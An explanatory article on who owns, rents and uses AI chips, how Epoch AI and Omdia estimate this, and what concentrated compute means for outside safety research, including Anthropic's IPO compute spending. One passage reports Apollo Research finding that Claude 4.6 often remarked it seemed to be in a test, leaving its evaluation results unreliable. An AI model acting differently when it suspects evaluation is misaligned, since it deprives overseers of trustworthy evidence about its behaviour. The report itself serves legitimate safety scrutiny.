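# Who holds the computing power for AI, and how that decides who can do safety research

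## AI chips, and why safety research needs them

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic inside AI models, and a few large companies own most of those chips. AI safety research is work to find, understand or reduce the ways AI systems can cause harm, and some of it needs the same hardware. Company staff do part of that research. Academics, government institutes and independent testers do the rest, usually with far fewer chips, and several authors have argued that this limits who can check the most advanced systems.

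### What the chips do

Today's AI models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how data pass through a network's layers of connected units, where every connection has a strength, called a weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections and adds up the results, and the next layer does the same with the output. The arithmetic is simple, but a large model has billions of weights and so requires an enormous number of calculations. Most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a suitable chip can do many of them at the same time.

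AI chips are designed around that fact. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an introduction by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, lists the leading examples as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, descended from chips for computer graphics), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

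No single chip can train an advanced AI model in a practical amount of time. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations to train. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work, and would probably run out of memory. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin.

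That exchange is why operators build clusters, which are groups of chips joined by very fast links. A thousand GPUs in a thousand separate offices would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. A university that won a grant for such a rack would still need a building that could power and cool it. Methods for spreading training over several sites have improved, and Bengio and colleagues report that many projects now depend less on a single large site.

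### Training a model and running it

Training sets a network's weights. The developer feeds examples to the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour.

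Inference is the use of the model once training is over, and it requires chips. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of a training run, but at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, and the computing power needed for each answer has gone up. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they reply. AI agents, which are models with tools such as a web browser, may go through many rounds of this to finish one task.

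The computing a researcher has to pay for depends on which of these activities the study involves. Putting test questions to a finished model requires only inference. Changing the model's behaviour requires fine-tuning, a further bit of training, which can be cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one. To learn how different training data would have changed a model, a researcher has to pre-train at least a small model on that data. To study a model's internal workings, a researcher needs a copy of it on chips where they can inspect the weights and the numbers passing between layers.

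### How people count compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each A100 does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a cluster of that size does about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the work by the speed gives some 67 million seconds, so GPT-4's cluster would have needed a little over two years to train Grok 4 if every chip always ran at its rated speed. Real clusters run slower, so the training would have taken longer.

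A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Four GPUs running for a week come to 672 chip-hours, and so do 672 GPUs running for an hour. The unit suits bills and grants, but it means little without the name of the chip. Chip-hours also don't show how many chips a group can use at once, which matters to small research groups. If a model's weights fill the memory of sixteen chips, a group with four can't run it at full size just by waiting four times as long.

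Chips differ in speed, so comparing two companies' holdings requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for an H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are short, imprecise numbers that suit AI work. One TPUv7, a Google chip, equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a company with 1,000 TPUv7s and 500 H100s has about 2,300 + 500 = 2,800 H100-equivalents.

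H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic. How fast a cluster finishes a job also depends on how much memory the chips have, how quickly they can read it and how well they communicate, and these have not kept pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance doubled about every 2.3 years, but memory capacity only about every four. The choice of measure can therefore make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that allows for memory and communication, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing who has more chips, but they are a poor guide to how long a given experiment will take.

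Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. A fixed research grant therefore buys more computation each year but a rapidly shrinking fraction of a frontier training run.

### Who is involved

Frontier labs are the companies that train some of the world's most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists five US developers as having the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). The leading Chinese labs have fewer resources but compete with them on model capability.

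The hyperscalers are the very large owners of data centres, namely Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They overlap with the frontier labs. Google owns chips and has a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, but the lab gets only part of the company's compute. Google rents much of the rest to customers or uses it for things like search. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A ranking of compute owners can therefore look quite different from a ranking of users.

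Universities used to be close to the centre of the field. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI could identify none from academia. A typical academic in a survey that year could use about four GPUs at a time. Public bodies provide funding, own some computers and test models. The US government's pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself.

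Outside evaluators, some of them non-profits, test models they did not build. When one of them, Apollo Research, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave otherwise. A developer might have reached the same conclusion about its own model. The argument about compute depends partly on whether it would have done so and published the conclusion.

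### What safety research includes

The Apollo case comes from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The agenda leaves out policy research and divides technical safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by measuring how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Work on development covers what happens before release, such as filtering dangerous text out of the training data. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that the other measures don't prevent, for example by repairing software flaws faster. The priorities include third-party audits and secure facilities for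 carrying them out.

Some safety work, such as a system for reporting incidents, needs hardly any chips, while other work needs a lot. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that legitimate safety work can advance both safety and capabilities. Anyone who tries to count "compute for safety" therefore has to decide which research to include.

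### The argument about compute

Many sources mention the worry, usually in a sentence or two. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, gives one of the fuller versions. It says that groups without industrial-scale compute can still study efficient methods, smaller models and applications, but may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge claims about frontier systems". The argument has four premises.

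1. A few organisations hold most of the compute.
2. Some important safety research cannot be done without a large amount of compute.
3. Outside researchers cannot get that compute, or a substitute for it, on adequate terms.
4. Safety work inside the companies cannot replace work by outsiders.

Therefore, concentrated compute narrows who can check advanced AI.

If a few organisations "hold" most AI compute, that could mean they own, rent or use it. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that owners rent chips out, and adds that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than academics can afford. If that is right, price shuts researchers out, and concentrated ownership affects them mainly by influencing prices and who gets access first.

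The claim about research needs seems modest because it covers only some research. How much safety research needs large amounts of computing power depends largely on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, researchers cannot find it by studying small ones. But they can learn a lot on a modest budget if most behaviours appear in small models too.

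Outsiders can do some safety research without their own chips, which complicates the argument that they need them. A company can let them query its model over the internet, using the company's chips, or it can hand out credits or bring evaluators inside. Researchers can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore agenda, estimate that such models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) holds that independent assessment of the big companies' models requires access to the platforms on which those models run. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) focuses on information instead, arguing that access over the internet often doesn't reveal the internals that matter for safety, and that academic partnerships typically let the company decide what gets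 published. Chips alone would not solve these problems, because a professor with 10,000 H100s still could not inspect the weights of a model that its developer keeps private. The argument for compute in particular therefore depends on cases where an outsider has, or could have, the model and the permission but lacks the chips.

Nobody disputes that AI companies' own staff have the best access for safety research, but the companies' incentives are in doubt. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a position paper that argues for a different way of building AI systems, holds that frontier companies have reason to under-evaluate and under-report risks so they can release models sooner, though it does not measure the effect of this incentive. Safety research also competes with other work for chips. In Gan's model of a lab, any compute used for safety research is unavailable for serving customers or advancing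 the frontier, and he quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, which all have independent testing regimes. The case for giving outside researchers chips depends on these doubts about the companies, because if company staff could do all the checking as credibly as anyone else, it would still get done without outsiders.

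## Who owns, rents and uses AI chips

A company can own AI chips, rent them, or use them to build and run its models, and several companies are often involved with the same chips. Epoch AI's records name Oracle as the owner of a large cluster planned at Abilene, Texas, but the plan was for Oracle to lease it from another company and then lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A table of owners would count those chips as Oracle's and leave out OpenAI, whose models would run on them.

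OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their computing power from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a newer cloud company that specialises in AI), and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Some companies that own chips also rent them. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers.

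Chips can also change users without changing owners, and a list of owners would not show the change. For years, xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of its compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of Colossus 2.

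### Omdia's list for 2023

Many press reports on who had AI chips in 2023 are based on one chart by the market research firm Omdia, which estimates how many H100s each of Nvidia's main customers received. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* gives 150,000 each for Meta and Microsoft, and 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023) adds CoreWeave with 40,000, Baidu with 30,000 and Alibaba with 25,000. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* adds Tesla with 15,000. These figures add up to 610,000, but Tencent Technology puts the total at 650,000, so another 40,000 went to customers these reports don't name.

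The Chinese companies' chips differed slightly from the others. Tencent bought H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, and The Information describes the chart as covering both chips together. Its reporter showed the chart to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". Their view gives some support to the order of the buyers, but less to the exact numbers.

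The outlets disagree about the period the figures cover. PC Gamer says the purchases were made in a single quarter, the third of 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft and Meta would each receive their 150,000 GPUs "by the year's end", and Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs as Google* gives the same timeframe. Tencent Technology treats the figures as a running total up to the third quarter.

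If Omdia's own analysts are right, Nvidia can't have shipped 650,000 H100s in the third quarter alone. In *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis wrote that Nvidia shipped nearly half a million H100s and A100s (the H100's predecessor) combined that quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the figures cover the whole year or only the first nine months, but the whole year seems more likely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* reports an Omdia estimate of over 300,000 for the second. A nine-month total of 650,000 would then require a little under 300,000 H100s in the third quarter, with A100s making up the rest of that quarter's half million, which is possible. The whole-year reading is also possible if the chart lists only the largest customers,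 and it fits how SiliconANGLE and Thurrott reported Omdia's findings at the time. If the figures do cover the whole year, they are partly a forecast, because Omdia published them in November.

### How concentrated the 2023 purchases were

Two measures of concentration are common. The simpler is the combined share of the largest buyers. The other is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each buyer's percentage share. A single buyer would score 100² = 10,000, and ten equal buyers would score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large buyers extra weight, so two markets with the same top-two share can have different scores.

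| Buyer | Chips | Share of 650,000 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 150,000 | 23.1% | 533 |
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 23.1% | 533 |
| Google | 50,000 | 7.7% | 59 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 7.7% | 59 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 7.7% | 59 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | 7.7% | 59 |
| CoreWeave | 40,000 | 6.2% | 38 |
| Baidu | 30,000 | 4.6% | 21 |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Tesla | 15,000 | 2.3% | 5 |
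| Unnamed buyers | 40,000 | 6.2% | 0 to 38 |

Meta and Microsoft together have 300,000 of 650,000 chips, or 46%. The squares of the buyers' percentage shares add up to about 1,380 if the chips with no named buyer went to many small buyers, and about 1,420 if they all went to one. Dividing 10,000 by either sum gives about seven, which is the number of equal-sized buyers that would produce the same sum.

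These results depend heavily on the total of 650,000. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an independent estimate published on the forum LessWrong, puts Nvidia's 2023 production at around a million H100-equivalents. If that total is right and the chart covers the whole year, Meta and Microsoft took 30% of the year's supply rather than nearly half, and the index could be as low as about 580. They would still be far ahead of everyone else on the list.

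The chart also leaves out chips that Nvidia didn't make. This made little difference for most of the buyers in 2023, but Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and has a very large number of them. Omdia's list gives Google a third as many chips as Meta or Microsoft. Google would have needed more than 100,000 H100-equivalents of new TPUs that year to overtake them. Google's TPU v5e counts as about a fifth of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, so half a million of those would have been enough.

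Google probably installed enough TPUs in 2023 to top the list of buyers. Epoch AI relies on a report by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing over a gigawatt by September 2024. Epoch AI converts this to about 650,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4. Google would top the list if at least 16% of that stock arrived in 2023. If 200,000 H100-equivalents arrived that year, Google would have had 250,000 of the group's 850,000, or 29%. Counting those TPUs would raise the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, from about 1,400 to about 1,650.

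The same exercise works for the chips companies had accumulated by mid-2024, for which the evidence is better. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s since the start of 2022. It later derived each customer's share of sales from analysts' reports. Based on those shares, Microsoft would have had about 630,000 of them, Meta 330,000, and Amazon and Google about 240,000 each. Including TPUs raises Google's total to about 890,000 and moves it from joint third to first. Nvidia's prices are uncertain. If an H100 cost $20,000 instead of around $30,000, the same revenue would mean considerably more Nvidia chips, but Google would still come first, by about a tenth.

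OpenAI is missing from Omdia's list for a different reason: it rented its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the use of about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a year after it set off the rush for chips. That was twice as many as Google's entry on the list.

### Omdia's figures for 2024

A year later Omdia estimated purchases of all Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reports 485,000 for Microsoft, about 230,000 each for the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. The data-centre trade publication DCD adds about 200,000 for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla. Omdia estimated that Oracle bought 125,000.

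By number of Nvidia chips bought, Microsoft had pulled well ahead of Meta, and two Chinese companies had apparently overtaken Meta too. These counts are a misleading measure of computing power because they treat an H20 and an H100 as equal. *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, from heise online, explains that Chinese buyers got slimmed-down versions, the H800 and later the H20, and that the H20 had half the computing power. H100-equivalents are meant to correct for such differences.

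Nvidia was also no longer the only major outside supplier. According to heise online, Meta bought an estimated 173,000 Instinct MI300s from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and Microsoft bought 96,000. These brought Meta's total to nearly 400,000 new chips and Microsoft's to about 580,000, not counting chips they designed themselves.

Only one public statement is available to check Omdia's numbers, and it doesn't match them. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate. Meta never confirmed whether it did, and Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's report. Epoch AI points out that Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer of the newer Blackwell chips than it expected, which would widen the gap. Omdia's figures for single companies could therefore easily be off by a third.

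### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

The most complete estimates of ownership come from Epoch AI. It counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei that makers have sold or installed since 2022. At the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that the five hyperscalers' share rose to 71%, from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its newsletter gives rounder and slightly lower figures that show a similar rise, from about 60% to about two-thirds.

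Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner of AI chips, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of those (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

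These figures put the Herfindahl index somewhere between 1,150 and 1,500, which means AI compute is about as concentrated as if seven to nine equal-sized companies owned all of it. Google's quarter of the total contributes about 625 points, and Meta's 11 or 12% contributes about 130. The other three hyperscalers share about 35%, which adds 400 points if they are equal in size and about 700 if one of them is nearly as big as Google. The smaller owners add little. The index for Omdia's 2023 list is similar, although that list covers purchases of a single chip rather than everything companies have accumulated.

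Epoch AI can't fully break down who owns the remaining quarter or so. It thinks the most important of these owners are probably "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that focus on AI. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. Other owners include scientific organisations, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that want their own hardware. Nvidia also made around 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support or facilitate, though companies seem to own most of them. Universities with their own clusters are also in this group, but their share is too small to be listed separately.

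### How Epoch AI works out who owns what

Almost none of this data comes from chip counts that companies publish. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports every quarter. It splits the revenue by chip model, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its results, and divides by estimated prices to get a number of chips. It can check the result against one disclosure, Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025.

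Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who buys its chips, but it has repeatedly said that large cloud companies account for around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses estimates from financial and industry analysts to split that revenue between the companies. The analysts' estimates of Meta's share of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 average 9.5%. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from data centres, so if Meta bought only data-centre products, its share of data-centre revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

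Analysts published hardly any new estimates for 2025, and Nvidia's sales were growing very fast, so Epoch AI looked at Meta's total spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, a smaller part of that spending would have gone to Nvidia in 2025 than in 2024. That is hard to believe, because Meta was increasing its spending because of AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It made similar adjustments for the other companies until the total matched Nvidia's statements.

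The owners are easier to identify for chips that a hyperscaler designs for itself. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. This may change for TPUs, since Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, which are far fewer.

A simulation then draws thousands of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and Epoch AI reports the median result with a range that covers 90% of the results. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, nearly every buyer's total is too low, but the order of the buyers stays the same. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when there's little doubt about which has more chips. For the same reason, the hyperscalers' combined share is probably more reliable than the number of chips that any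 one of them owns.

The ranges don't reflect some weaknesses in the estimates. Epoch AI uses Omdia's 2024 estimates as one of its inputs, so its ranking of Nvidia's customers isn't an independent check on Omdia's. For Oracle's 2024 purchases, Omdia's estimate is the only one. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be in use until months later. Epoch AI also uses "ownership" informally to mean roughly who controls the chips, and outside investors or a data-centre developer may legally own part of them.

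The Chinese total leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls, although Epoch AI now publishes a separate estimate of those. Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. Even several times that number would add little to a total of 20 million. The Chinese total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody seems to have a good figure for those.

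### Who used them

For safety research, who uses the chips matters at least as much as who owns them, because a lab's researchers can run experiments just as well on rented chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI published compute estimates for the five developers it believes have the most compute. The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
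|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google owned the most compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents or three times what OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more to use than any other lab. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with the company's other services. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta also divided its chips, with about half used for frontier AI and half for the systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

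OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, its computing power rose about 17-fold while its power capacity rose less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. There is little evidence on Anthropic's capacity. Part of it is an internal OpenAI memo that put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts, which is weak evidence because it is a competitor's guess.

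Estimates of a developer's computing power depend partly on choices about which chips to count. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, using chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total, and estimates that decisions like this could change the developers' figures by 10 to 25%.

The estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, which would put the five labs' share at about 38%. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Five companies owned 71% of all AI compute, but the five best-supplied frontier labs probably used less than half. Less advanced language models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology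 and robotics account for much of the rest.

There is therefore good evidence that a few organisations own most of the compute, but it is doubtful that frontier labs use most of it. Because the labs have not taken every chip, outside researchers with money can usually rent some. They are bidding against the labs, however, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

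OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, against about threefold for the world. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20% and keep growing that much faster than the world would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as naive arithmetic rather than a forecast, since supply may not keep up and investment may slow. Still, it suggests that the use of AI compute could become as concentrated as its ownership fairly soon.

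These totals don't show how much of a lab's compute its researchers get. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users. If that split still held in December, its research and training had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s. It is much harder to tell from outside how much of that went to safety.

### Companies and public bodies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers both corporate and public ownership, using a dataset of individual AI clusters with their chips, owners and locations. Companies' share of the clusters' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.

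The public sector's share of computing power fell even though its total grew. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, these rates would multiply public computing power by about 34 and private by nearly 400. A government laboratory could have far better machines in 2025 than in 2019 and still be much further behind the companies.

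The United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had very small shares. Customers can rent many of these systems over the internet from anywhere, so a machine's location doesn't determine who can use it.

These figures come from a dataset that covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so companies' true share could in principle be very different from the 80% in the dataset. At 15% coverage, it would be 12% (0.15 × 80%) if every missing machine were public, and 97% if every missing machine were private.

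The dataset probably understates companies' share, because the machines missing from it are more likely to be corporate. Public bodies usually announce the supercomputers they pay for, while companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about theirs. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also suggest an undercount. They are based mainly on chip sales, so they don't depend on anyone announcing a cluster. Five companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and other companies own most of the rest. The true corporate share is probably above 80%.

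The growth in companies' share since 2019 is less certain than the share today. If the dataset covered private machines well in 2019 but less well later, as companies became more secretive, the real increase was larger than the recorded rise from 40% to 80%. If the dataset also missed many company clusters in 2019, companies may already have had well over 40% then, and the increase was smaller.

The estimates of China's share are harder to reconcile. China has 15% of performance in the supercomputer dataset, but Chinese companies own only about 5% of the chips in Epoch AI's estimates. The first figure covers clusters located in China in early 2025, while the second covers chips that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of that year, after a period of decline in their share. The dataset may also include a larger fraction of China's clusters than of America's, though Chinese secrecy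 would make the 15% figure too low. Both estimates put the United States far ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Even the public sector's share overstates what academics can use, because it includes machines at government laboratories. University safety researchers can't count on getting any time on those machines, and the US national laboratories use their GPU clusters for conventional scientific simulations as well as AI.

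## Compute spending, and the share that goes to safety research

Reports about AI spending quote at least four different sums. Capital spending is what a data centre's owner spends on buildings, power equipment and chips. A lab's compute bill is what it pays in a year to use chips, mostly as rent to their owners. The cost of a training run is the part of that bill spent on training one model. A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for computing in future years.

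Adding these sums together would count some of the money twice. If Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the purchase counts toward Microsoft's capital spending and the rent toward OpenAI's compute bill, though both are for the same chips. Microsoft pays for the chips once and then collects rent on them for years, so capital spending reflects how much computing power the owners expect to use or sell later. Some capital spending also goes to chips that have little to do with frontier models, such as those Meta uses to select advertisements.

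The compute cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. A lab that trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days uses 50,000 × 60 × 24 = 72 million chip-hours, so each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $72 million to the cost. But a lab that could afford only this run probably couldn't have produced the model, because it also needs compute for the experiments that show how to train it. Epoch AI estimated, in an analysis that Gan cites, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

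### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic disclosed its compute bill because it plans to sell shares to the public. A US company that does this must file a registration statement (an S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September 2026, and Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports from the draft filing that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its operating expenses. It spent $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Gan cites the filing's figure for April to June 2026, $5.56 billion, which is four times the amount for the same months of 2025. Revenue grew even faster, so compute spending fell as a share of revenue, from 201% in the first half of 2025 to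 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

OpenAI probably spent more on compute than Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. If most of the Microsoft money was for compute, OpenAI's spending on compute from Microsoft alone was about twice Anthropic's compute bill that year.

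Anthropic's filing also gives an idea of what the compute was for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the figures for two half-years:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
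| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

The cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For Anthropic, this is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. The $2.38 billion cost of revenue equals 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill, but paying customers' actual share is smaller if the cost of revenue includes expenses other than compute. Subtracting the estimate for free users as well leaves $5.93 billion, or 66% of the bill, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

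Anthropic says in the filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so weak demand doesn't explain the low share for customers. Gan infers that the company holds back chips it could have used to earn money because it values research more, partly to stay ahead of its rivals. The percentages are shares of spending. Anthropic pays more per unit for compute it rents at short notice, so a use that relied on such rentals would take a larger share of spending than of chips.

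The accounts don't separate safety research from other research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that the September draft gives no figure for spending on safety research, although Anthropic acknowledges in it that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. In Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the October version, safety is somewhere inside the $5.93 billion. The company may not have a precise number itself. Gan quotes its statement that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Investors can roughly estimate the cost of serving customers, but they can't tell from these accounts whether safety research got $50 million or $500 million.

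### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Estimates of Anthropic's future spending vary, but they are much larger than its current bill. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blog thezvi, put its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating the last two as interchangeable, because Reuters used the earlier draft of the filing, while MarketWatch combined firm obligations with spending that may never happen. Anthropic left its own total out of the public filing.

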